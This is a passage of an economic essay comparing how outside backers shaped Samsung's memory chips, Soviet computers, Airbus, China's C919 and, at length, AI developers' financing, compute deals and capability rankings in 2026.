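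American pressure on Japanese chipmakers helped rescue Samsung's chip business. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese chips in America, and Japanese companies cut production. A shortage of 256-kilobit chips followed in 1987, just as demand from American computer makers grew, and Samsung quickly paid off its losses. Ernst (1998) adds in *Catching-Up, Crisis and Industrial Upgrading* that American companies deliberately cultivated Korean suppliers to weaken the hold of the Japanese ones. In 1992 Samsung shipped more DRAM than any other company and developed the first 64-megabit chip, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next 40 Years, Driving Technological Leap Forward*.

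Scholars disagree about the Korean state's role in the chip industry. Kim finds that the state gave the conglomerates no meaningful direct help in the hard years from 1983 to 1986, and that the public electronics institute was too weak to help much. Goldberg and colleagues write that the government paid for the vast majority of Korean chip research through the 1980s and pushed the conglomerates towards more advanced products. Ernst stresses subsidised credit and protection from imports, which the state tied to performance targets.

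Much of the disagreement disappears once the state's help is dated. In the 1970s the Korean state steered loans at negative real interest rates to companies that invested in heavy industry and exported what they made. Those loans helped the chaebol grow large enough to absorb huge losses in the 1980s. The state also spent on research, but research was cheap compared with factories. The three Korean chipmakers invested more than $4 billion in production equipment between 1983 and 1989. When Samsung's chip business was in danger, the rest of the group provided the money that kept it going.

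Whether that money came from an outside backer depends, as with Google and its AI laboratory, on whether the challenger is Samsung's chip business or the whole group. If it is the whole group, the money was Samsung's own, and the outside backers were the state and the companies that sold it licences. Either way, foreign designs were essential at the start.

Two other chaebol had the same government and the same kind of family money but did worse. Hyundai, which had never made electronics, chose a type of memory chip that was harder to make than DRAM, and its Silicon Valley subsidiary produced designs that failed in mass production. Hyundai switched to DRAM in 1985 with designs licensed from a small American company, but less than 30% of its 256-kilobit chips worked. Its breakthrough came from making chips under contract for Texas Instruments between 1986 and 1991, which taught it to run the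 process. The business made its first profit in 1988. Goldstar, now LG, waited until 1989 to commit to DRAM and bought its technology from Hitachi.

Samsung had owned a small chipmaker since the 1970s, so it began with engineers who had processed wafers. The three chaebol also differed in other ways, notably in their owners' willingness to take risks, but they succeeded in the order expected from their absorptive capacity. Hyundai's recovery also resembles the experience of the Italian and Chinese factories, where instruction brought improvements that new equipment alone could not.

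Samsung's success was largely limited to memory chips. In 1993 memory made up 84.7% of Korean chip production, compared with 27.5% of world chip demand. Korean chipmakers paid royalties equal to 14% of their sales in 1992 and 16% in 1993, mostly to American companies. The Asia Business Daily still describes Samsung as a follower in chips other than memory. Memory chips are a standard product that rewards heavy investment and careful manufacturing, which suited a challenger with a rich parent company. Processors depended more on design skill, which was harder for Samsung to buy.

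### How learning crosses borders

Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Taiwan's government began in the 1970s with a pilot plant that used technology from the American company RCA, and spun off the chipmaker TSMC in 1987. The American industry also had a backer, the US military, which bought 72% of all integrated circuits produced in 1965 and required its contractors to share what they learned.

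China spent heavily for decades without reaching the frontier in any part of the chip industry. Its subsidies weren't unusually large for the size of its market, according to Goldberg and colleagues, who attribute the difference to access to technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies, and American companies were willing to teach them. Until the 2010s, China also bought too few chips for its own use to gain much leverage by offering access to its market. But four or five countries are a small sample, and the allies had other advantages, such as open export markets. The finding is much better evidence that foreign know-how was necessary in this industry than that it was sufficient.

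The reason know-how matters so much is that chipmakers' costs fall with experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22%, which by the usual definition means that the cost of a chip falls 22% each time total output doubles. In formula,

unit cost = first cost × (experience)^−0.36

A newcomer that has made a tenth as many chips as the leader then has costs per chip about 2.3 times as high (10^0.36). Few companies could survive that without someone to cover their losses.

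The same estimates imply that experience spreads between companies in different countries, through shared customers, equipment suppliers and engineers who change jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that each company gains a fifth of every rival's experience. If the leader has made 100 units and the newcomer 10, the newcomer has the equivalent of 30 units of experience and the leader 102. The newcomer's costs are then 1.55 times the leader's. If a backer pays for ten more units of production, that falls to about 1.4 times. If experience did not spread, the same ten units would leave the newcomer's costs at 1.8 times the leader's.

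In this example the leak is worth more than the subsidy, but it depends on other people's cooperation. Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies can restrict access to their best technology and shut out whole countries, and a challenger that is shut out must gain all of its experience by making chips at a loss.

### Copying IBM without IBM

The Soviet Union copied IBM's computer designs without the company's cooperation. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet organisations were building several incompatible kinds of computer, and software written for one would not run on the others. In December 1967 the government committed to a family modelled on IBM's, called the Unified System, or Ryad.

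Foreign machines were by then far superior, according to a University of Maryland thesis by Cappiello, who uses a historian's term for the choice, the "Make-or-Take" decision. Copying had a large advantage, because a machine that behaved like a System/360 could run the programs that Western companies had written for it. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that engineers at several Soviet institutes designed the first models, to run at 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second, and that factories in Minsk, Yerevan and Moscow built them. Socialist countries in Eastern Europe joined the project.

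The Soviet bloc planned to have 35,000 Ryad computers running by 1980, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). It made more than 15,000 in all, over about 30 years. Production fell behind the plan from the start because of funding cuts, poor planning, a shortage of specialists, software problems and weak coordination between the countries. IBM announced its next generation, the System/370, in 1970, before the first Ryad machines were in regular production. *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978) described the family as backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological and economic importance.

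Samsung and the Soviet Union both started from American designs, but Samsung paid to license its designs from a supplier that was ready to answer questions. It could also buy the best American and Japanese chipmaking machines. Soviet engineers had to work out the reasons for IBM's design choices from the finished computers, and by the time they understood one generation, IBM was selling another. Western export controls also kept them from getting the best manufacturing equipment.

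Copying may not have caused the lag. The Soviet government chose to copy because its industry was already behind, so the comparison with IBM can't show how much copying itself set the country back. Soviet designers had made good machines of their own, such as the BESM-6 of 1968, and the country might have done better by building on them. It might equally have ended up with several incompatible lines and even less software, but nobody tried that alternative on the same scale.

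### Why weapons have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that Gerschenkron's advantages of backwardness have largely gone in weapons, even though a latecomer can steal designs as well as learn that they work. Modern weapons have so many parts that must work together so precisely that copying one takes skills nearly as specialised as inventing it. Engineers learn these skills by building earlier weapons of the same kind, and can't get them from stolen designs.

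Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and by 1909 Germany had commissioned comparable ships, using steelworks and shipyards that already served civilian customers. China, by contrast, has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite extensive cyber-espionage. The American F-22 entered service in 2005 and the Chinese J-20 only in 2017. Early J-20s flew with Russian engines because China couldn't yet make good enough ones.

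The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the article, arguing that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli responded in The Diplomat with *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), in which they insisted that the United States leads. The journal that published the article also printed a challenge from Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh, along with Gilli and Gilli's reply, as *Correspondence* (2019).

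Farley's point matters for the question of backers because the same evidence shows failure if the goal is to lead and success if the goal is to overtake Europe and Russia. The two cases also differ in much besides complexity. Imperial Germany was one of the world's leading industrial economies when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China was poor when it began work on stealth. A weak recipient would cause the same delay as a complicated weapon.

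Events since 2019 also count somewhat against the strongest version of the argument. China now makes engines for the J-20, and in December 2024 it flew two new tailless combat aircraft in public. Outsiders can't compare their performance with that of American aircraft. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that stolen designs save the copier less time when the hard part is manufacturing, as it is with jet engines.

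### Airbus and launch aid

Jet engines and decades of experience also protect established makers of large airliners, yet Airbus broke into the market with government money. American companies dominated it in 1965, when the French, British and German governments began to study a wide-body aircraft. Two years later they agreed to pay the entire cost of developing what became the A300, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*. They formalised the consortium in 1970, and the A300 entered service in 1974.

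Airlines bought very few Airbus planes at first. In 1977 Airbus lent four A300s to the American airline Eastern for a six-month trial, and the next year Eastern ordered 23. A private company with so few early orders might not have lasted until then. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

Governments supported Airbus mainly through launch aid, which is a loan for developing a new aircraft. The company repays the loan out of sales, but need not repay it in full if the aircraft sells badly. According to Klepper (1994), in *Industrial Policy in the Transport Aircraft Industry*, European governments had paid at least $11–12 billion by the early 1990s, and some American estimates ran to $20 billion. ITIF (2018), an American think tank that favours support for Boeing, cites $22 billion in subsidies from a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO).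 These totals mix loans with grants, so they overstate the cost to taxpayers.

The subsidies alone don't explain Airbus's success, because the same governments backed aircraft that failed. The West German VFW 614, a small jet for short routes, found few customers and collapsed when the government withdrew its support in 1977. According to Works in Progress, the biggest single reason Airbus did better was its attention to what airlines wanted. Boeing's other rivals also had help. The US government guaranteed $250 million in loans to Lockheed in 1971, but Lockheed still left the airliner business in the 1980s.

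Airbus seems to have needed launch aid to reach its eventual size, and competent manufacturers and salesmen turned that aid into a lead. *Airbus's Industrial Flight Plan* (Rodriguez, 2023), a case study sympathetic to industrial policy, contrasts the 661 aircraft Airbus delivered in 2022 with Boeing's 480. Part of that difference came from Boeing's mistakes. Two crashes had grounded its 737 MAX in 2019 and 2020, and manufacturing defects stopped deliveries of its 787 for much of 2021 and 2022.

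### What Boeing lost and buyers gained

Airbus became a standard test of Brander and Spencer's theory that a subsidy can move profits from a foreign company to a domestic one. The economists Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman simulated the competition between Airbus and Boeing in the 1980s, and others, including Klepper, followed. All of them had to weigh how much airlines benefit from a second supplier against how much the industry loses when two manufacturers each gain less experience.

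Competition can raise manufacturers' costs while lowering prices, as an invented example shows. Aircraft makers traditionally reckon that the cost of each aircraft falls by 20% with each doubling of output. Suppose that Boeing alone would build 1,000 aircraft, the last costing $100 million, and sell them for $150 million each. If Airbus takes half the market, each company builds only 500, the last costing $125 million, but competition lowers the price to $140 million.

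| For 1,000 aircraft | Boeing alone | Boeing and Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $150 million | $140 million |
| Final cost per aircraft | $100 million | $125 million |
| Boeing's profit | $50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Airbus's profit | none | $7.5 billion |
| Airlines' saving | none | $10 billion |

Boeing loses $42.5 billion, while airlines and Airbus together gain $17.5 billion. The $25 billion difference is the extra cost of both companies learning the same things. The calculation leaves out the launch aid. It also uses the final cost for every aircraft, which makes both companies look more profitable than they would be. It assumes that airlines buy the same number of aircraft at either price and that a monopolist would improve its aircraft as fast as a company with a competitor. Both assumptions make Airbus's entry look worse than it was.

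Actual prices are firmer evidence. In 1992 the United States and Europe agreed to limit direct government support to a third of an aircraft's development cost. By one estimate, wide-body prices then rose by about 3.7%, consistent with a 5% rise in the manufacturers' costs. Part of the subsidy had therefore been going to airlines, many of them outside the countries whose taxpayers funded it.

Airbus also received launch aid for the A380, which could carry more than 500 passengers. The same work estimated in advance that the A380 could cut the share of Boeing's 747 in the market for long-range wide-bodies by up to 14.8 percentage points, but would take even more sales from Airbus's own large aircraft. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251. Boeing had public support too, and the WTO ruled against subsidies on both sides. It authorised the United States to retaliate by $7.5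 billion a year in 2019, and the European Union by $4 billion a year in 2020.

### China's C919 and its foreign engines

China set up the state company COMAC in 2008 to build a competitor to the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. Its C919 first flew in 2017 and entered service with China Eastern Airlines in 2023. The Airbus A300 took about half as long, seven years from the governments' agreement to its first passengers. In 2024, COMAC delivered about a dozen C919s, while Airbus delivered 766 aircraft.

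COMAC has had two of the advantages that Airbus had, long-term public funding and guaranteed demand, in COMAC's case because the state owns China's largest airlines. It buys its engines from CFM International, a joint venture of the American company GE and the French company Safran. Airbus also relied on foreign engines at first, and it succeeded even though its first A300s flew with GE engines.

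In late May 2025 the United States suspended licences to export engine technology to COMAC during a trade dispute, and it restored them about five weeks later. China is developing its own engine for the C919, but until it is ready, Washington can stop production however much Beijing spends. Europe's governments never faced that risk with Airbus, because the United States objected to their subsidies but still let GE supply engines.

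COMAC's slow start has other causes besides engines. It had built only one jet before, a much smaller one, while the partners in Airbus had built many airliners, and without European or American certification the C919 can't enter the largest markets outside China. The American suspension was too short to show whether a permanent one would slow COMAC for years or push it to finish its own engine sooner.

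### The cases side by side

These projects differ in much besides the help they received, and their fame makes them a poor sample.

| Case | Outside help | Internal capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Stolen designs, captured uranium | Strong physicists, first call on state resources | Test in 1949, perhaps two years sooner than without help |
| British bomb | Wartime work in America, cut off in 1946 | Los Alamos veterans, little money | Test in 1952, before American help resumed |
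| Chinese bomb | Soviet plants and training until 1960, no bomb design | Physicists trained abroad, determined leaders | Test in 1964, probably some years sooner |
| Japanese memory chips | Government paid 29 of 73 billion yen; American equipment | Rich electronics companies, good quality control | World lead until about 1990 |
| Samsung memory chips | Foreign licences, earlier state credit; group money if the parent counts as a backer | Some chip experience, a willingness to bear losses | First in DRAM in 1992, a follower in other chips |
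| Soviet computers | IBM's designs without IBM's cooperation | Able designers, too few specialists, weak coordination | Compatible machines, a generation behind |
| Airbus | Launch aid for decades, American engines | Experienced manufacturers, attention to airlines | Ahead of Boeing in deliveries in 2003 |
| C919 | State money, guaranteed buyers, engines that Washington can withhold | Little experience with large airliners | In service since 2023, in small numbers |

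## AI companies compared by who finances them

Half a dozen American and European companies are trying to build the most capable AI models, and they finance the work differently. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors and suppliers, while Google and Meta mostly spend what they earn from advertising. If outside backing decides who leads, the amount each company has received should help predict its place on a common scale of model capability.

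This section compares companies on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI), then the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and then Google.

Google had climbed to third in the Intelligence Index by November 17. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60.

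| Developer | Largest backers | What they supply | What they get | Outside money raised | Place on Sept 4 / Nov 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Broadcom | Cash, cloud computing, chips, credit, access to customers | Shares, compute contracts, fees on sales | About $127 billion by June 2026, $105 billion more in November | 1 / 1 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank | Cash, cloud computing, chips | Shares, compute contracts, rights to use its models (Microsoft) | About $180 billion | 2 / 2 |
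| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, its parent | Cash, data centres | Ownership | About $42 billion before it joined SpaceX | 4 / below 3 |
| Mistral | ASML | Cash | About 11% of the shares | About €2.8 billion by September 2025 | Below 7 / below 3 |
| Google | None, if its parent Alphabet counts as part of it | – | – | Pays from revenue | 7 / 3 |
| Meta | None | – | – | Pays mostly from revenue | 3 / below 3 |

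The money totals are approximate. Most of them add up announced funding rounds, which can include money that backers had already promised. The $65 billion round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May, for example, included $15 billion that cloud companies had previously committed. The $127 billion figure comes from the data company PitchBook (2026), which describes it as capital Anthropic has "deployed". Anthropic still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so the figure must be money raised rather than spent.

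### OpenAI: from donations to Microsoft to many suppliers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its supporters pledged $1 billion but had contributed only about $130 million by 2019, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, the $110B deal*. That was enough to produce GPT-2, a language model that could write a passable page of text, in February 2019. Five months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. It also built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips. OpenAI used Microsoft's machines to train GPT-3, a model more than 100 times as large as GPT-2.

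Microsoft invested in OpenAI again in 2021, and in January 2023, two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it announced that it was investing about $10 billion more. In return it got a large stake, the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products and, for several years, the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI gradually negotiated an end to that exclusivity. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%.

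In February 2026 OpenAI announced a much larger round with other backers. It closed at $122 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon will pay $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technical milestone. OpenAI has since postponed its stock market listing, probably to 2027, so it may not receive most of Amazon's money for some time. Nvidia also contributed less than it had suggested in September 2025, when it talked of investing up to $100 billion.

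Nvidia and Amazon both invest in OpenAI and supply its computing capacity. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion in New Funding to Fuel Global AI Scaling* reports that, along with Nvidia's money, OpenAI secured three gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity for running its models and two for training them. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) OpenAI had already agreed to buy $38 billion of Amazon's cloud services. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI raises $110B at $730B valuation, expands AWS and Nvidia partnerships* (2026) reports that, with the new investment, OpenAI expanded that agreement by $100 billion over eight years, including two gigawatts of Amazon's own Trainium chips. In an October 2025 deal to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of chips, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed the chips and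 AMD's share price rose.

### Anthropic: several rival backers at once

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised hundreds of millions of dollars before they had a product. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in 2023, and Google invested at about the same time. By mid-2025 the two cloud companies had supplied roughly two thirds of the money Anthropic had raised. Their share has since fallen to about a third because ordinary investment funds supplied most of the big rounds of 2026.

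Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, and Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. That article draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* gives $13 billion invested by Amazon and $20 billion still to come. Both articles' Amazon figures total $33 billion, so they probably differ only over whether to count a recent $5 billion payment as already made.

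Anthropic in turn must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with the chip designer Broadcom. About 80% of the commitments in an earlier draft of its prospectus were similarly unavoidable, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

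The cloud companies also bring customers. Businesses can buy Anthropic's Claude models through their existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts. Hindustan Times reported that such sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first six months of 2026. The cloud company earns a fee on each sale, and Anthropic's fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year.

Anthropic seems to be limited mainly by compute. It told investors that customers want more than it has the capacity to serve, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic has an obvious reason to say this, since it has just signed up for hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity. But it also rents machines from a direct competitor, which it would be unlikely to do if it had plenty of its own.

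### SpaceXAI and Mistral

SpaceXAI began as xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI raised about $42 billion in shares and debt in its four largest rounds before joining his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed on the stock market that June. Some reports give $86 billion, which probably includes the extra 15% of shares that underwriters can usually sell.

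With this money SpaceXAI built some of the largest AI data centres in the world, but its models still trail the leaders. On June 7, 2026, Grok 4.3 scored 53.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's best public model scored 61.4 (MEO Advisors, *AA Intelligence Index*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, SpaceX had disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, though it could cancel much of the original agreement with 90 days' notice.

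A developer short of compute would not rent so much of it to a rival, so SpaceXAI was probably limited mainly by something else, such as researchers, good data or paying customers. Alternatively, Anthropic may have offered SpaceXAI more for its machines than SpaceXAI could earn by using them. Even then, Anthropic was getting more out of each chip than SpaceXAI was.

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion round and became Mistral's largest shareholder. ASML does not make AI chips, so it could offer Mistral money and be a prestigious customer, but it could not supply compute. After that round, Mistral had raised about €2.8 billion in total, less than a fiftieth of what OpenAI has raised.

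Mistral had no models among the 13 with the highest scores on June 7. Four Chinese companies did, despite American limits on the chips they can buy, so a shortage of resources can't fully explain Mistral's absence. Mistral also has less reason to compete for first place, because many of its customers are European governments and companies that want a supplier outside the United States.

### Companies that spend their own money

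Google and Meta are the comparison group because neither needed a backer to start building AI models. Both can outspend most challengers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026).

Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, two years before OpenAI had its first billion dollars. Yet in early September 2026, Google was behind two Chinese companies on the index. It then took first place with Gemini 4 Carbon and held it until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it in November. Google's financing did not change in those ten weeks. Developers release their best models months apart, so the ranking on any day partly reflects who released a model most recently.

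Meta's fall lasted longer. In April 2025 it released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models that disappointed many developers. Llama 4 Maverick scores 18.4 on the June 2026 version of the index, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was almost a year old when Llama 4 came out. Meta was then spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and equipment, so it is unlikely to have fallen behind for lack of money.

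Meta responded by buying expertise. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, offering some of them pay packages that the press reported were worth $100 million or more. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and by September Meta was third on the index.

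Meta's recovery looks more complete on some tests than on others. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates documents and other office work, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1857, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1866 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1856. With a margin of error of about 26 points, the three were effectively tied. But on October 27 Artificial Analysis dropped that test from its index and added harder ones, many with secret questions. On the new version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57, while no Meta model scored above 50.

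Chinese steel plants that missed their Soviet training in 1960 could not hire the experts back at any price. Meta was able to hire experienced researchers, and it went from a failed model to a competitive one in about a year. Money can replace internal capacity more easily in AI than in steel, as long as experienced researchers are willing to change employers. Meta still needed a very large sum, and even its finances have limits. In October 2026 it was trying to raise as much as $95 billion from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

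Amazon and Microsoft are stronger evidence against the idea that money alone is enough to lead in AI. Both have budgets as large as Google's, train their own models and supply the leading developers, but neither was among the top seven developers in September. However, their capital spending overstates the resources behind their own models, because much of it pays for data centres that OpenAI, Anthropic and other customers use.

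### Does money predict rank?

The test is cleaner for the four developers that raised money from outside. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. For n companies it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a company's place by money and its place by capability. With four companies there are only 24 possible orders, so it is easy to count how many would agree with the index at least as well by chance. The capability order in every row below is that of September 4, 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Mistral.

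| Money raised by | Order from most to least money | Correlation with rank | Possible orders that agree at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Mistral | 0.4 | 9 of 24 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Mistral | 0.8 | 4 of 24 |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Mistral | 1.0 | 1 of 24 |

Funding totals match the ranking perfectly only if they include money that Anthropic raised after it took the lead. If money caused the ranking, the earliest totals should predict it best, because AI companies need time to turn capital into models. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the relevant totals for the September 2026 ranking are those from July 2025. They match it little better than a random order would. In July 2025 xAI had raised about $22 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion.

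Four companies are far too few for a firm conclusion, and swapping any two of them changes the result a lot. Mistral had by far the least money and ranked last in every row. The other three each had more than $15 billion by mid-2025, and their order did not match their funding. This is what one would expect if a developer needs a certain minimum to compete and money beyond that matters less.

Spending on compute gives a similar result. OpenAI expected to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, about 40% of OpenAI's expected rate. If capability depended only on effective compute, and effective compute grew 50-fold a year, Anthropic should have trailed OpenAI by ln 2.5/ln 50 years, or just under three months,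 but it was ahead.

Part of the explanation is how the two companies use their machines. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, most of whom pay nothing, and serving them takes a lot of compute. Anthropic used at least two thirds of its compute for training, research and its own staff, so the gap in research compute may be much smaller than the gap in total spending. Anthropic's spending was also rising fast, so its spending in the first half of the year understates the full-year total.

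Inflection AI and Anthropic had each raised about $1.5 billion by June 2023, but the two companies then diverged. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with two partners. Most of its money came from a $1.3 billion round in June 2023, funded by Microsoft, Nvidia and several technology billionaires. Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and in March 2024 it released a model that it described as close to GPT-4, which was then a year old. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

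Inflection had the chips and a respectable model. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but little revenue, and the next model would have cost far more than the last. Anthropic wasn't obviously the better business, with only $41 million of revenue in 2023, but Amazon and Google had promised it billions. Investors may have correctly judged Anthropic the stronger team, or Anthropic may have survived because it found richer backers in time. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI, so it needed another leading developer less than Amazon did. Its support for Inflection ended with Microsoft hiring Inflection's researchers.

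### Investment that returns as purchases

Many of the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic come from companies that then receive some of the money back as payment for chips or cloud services. Critics call this circular financing. In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's services. The services cost the cloud company $6 billion to supply.

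Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's computing power. The cloud company books $10 billion of sales and $4 billion of profit, so its net cash outlay for $10 billion of shares is only $6 billion. In effect, it has swapped computing power for shares. A pension fund would have to pay the full $10 billion, so a supplier can afford to back a riskier developer. The developer, however, can't spend the money elsewhere, and anyone who adds the investment to the sales counts the same $10 billion twice.

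The real deals are bigger on the purchasing side:

| Backer and developer | Invested and promised | Developer's purchase commitment | Purchases per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $33 billion | $110 billion | $3.30 |
| Google and Anthropic | $43 billion | $114.5 billion | $2.70 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | $2.80 |

Even if the backers pay everything they have promised, their money will cover only 30% to 38% of what the developers have agreed to spend with them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Part of the financing can therefore fairly be called circular, but the larger danger is that the developers' revenue may not grow fast enough to meet the commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt the company.

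The gap between Anthropic's compute commitments and its revenue changes quickly. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once fully delivered, more than twice its annualised revenue in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of October, annualised revenue was $81 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, so the commitments were only about 27% larger than revenue. Revenue growth slowed, however, from about 140% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third.

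Some backers provide credit. Broadcom agreed to let Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash and that the 9% annual interest is added to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. In other deals, a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, with Broadcom guaranteeing much of the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

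Compute bought through circular financing still trains models, so these deals don't weaken the case that backers help developers. But a list of a developer's resources may count the same resource twice, as cash and as compute. Backers' willingness to invest is also weaker evidence of a developer's quality than it seems, because a backer can gain in other ways. Amazon, for example, would gain from Anthropic's purchases even if its Anthropic shares did badly.

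Amazon's investment in Anthropic has done very well so far. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on it in a single quarter. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of notes from 2023 and 2024 that it could convert into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. At Anthropic's November listing price of $83 a share, those would be worth about $153 billion.

### What rights backers get

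The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has studied what cloud companies get in return for investing in AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to hand over information about three partnerships, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. Its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

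The staff found that the cloud companies had received large shareholdings and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. They also held consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees. The agreements required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Cloud partners could see developers' sensitive technical and business information, although all three build competing models.

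The staff were concerned that these terms could make it hard for developers to switch to another cloud, make it harder for start-ups without such a partner to get computing power and engineers, and let the cloud companies learn things about AI development that nobody else can. The staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which his colleague Melissa Holyoak joined, supported the report only in part.

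Anthropic's later contracts give its backers less control than these findings might suggest. Amazon has non-voting shares and no board seat, and its stake can't exceed 12% unless Amazon waives the limit. After the listing, Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on important matters through one special share, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and sells Claude through all three big cloud providers.

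Competition between backers probably explains much of this. A developer that several cloud companies want can refuse terms that OpenAI accepted from Microsoft in 2019, when OpenAI had only one serious offer. The lock-in that worried FTC staff remains in a milder form. Anthropic warned investors that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow, and that the cloud companies could favour their own models. China's airliner programme, which depends on one foreign engine maker, is far more exposed to a supplier that changes its mind.

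### When the Pentagon turned against Anthropic

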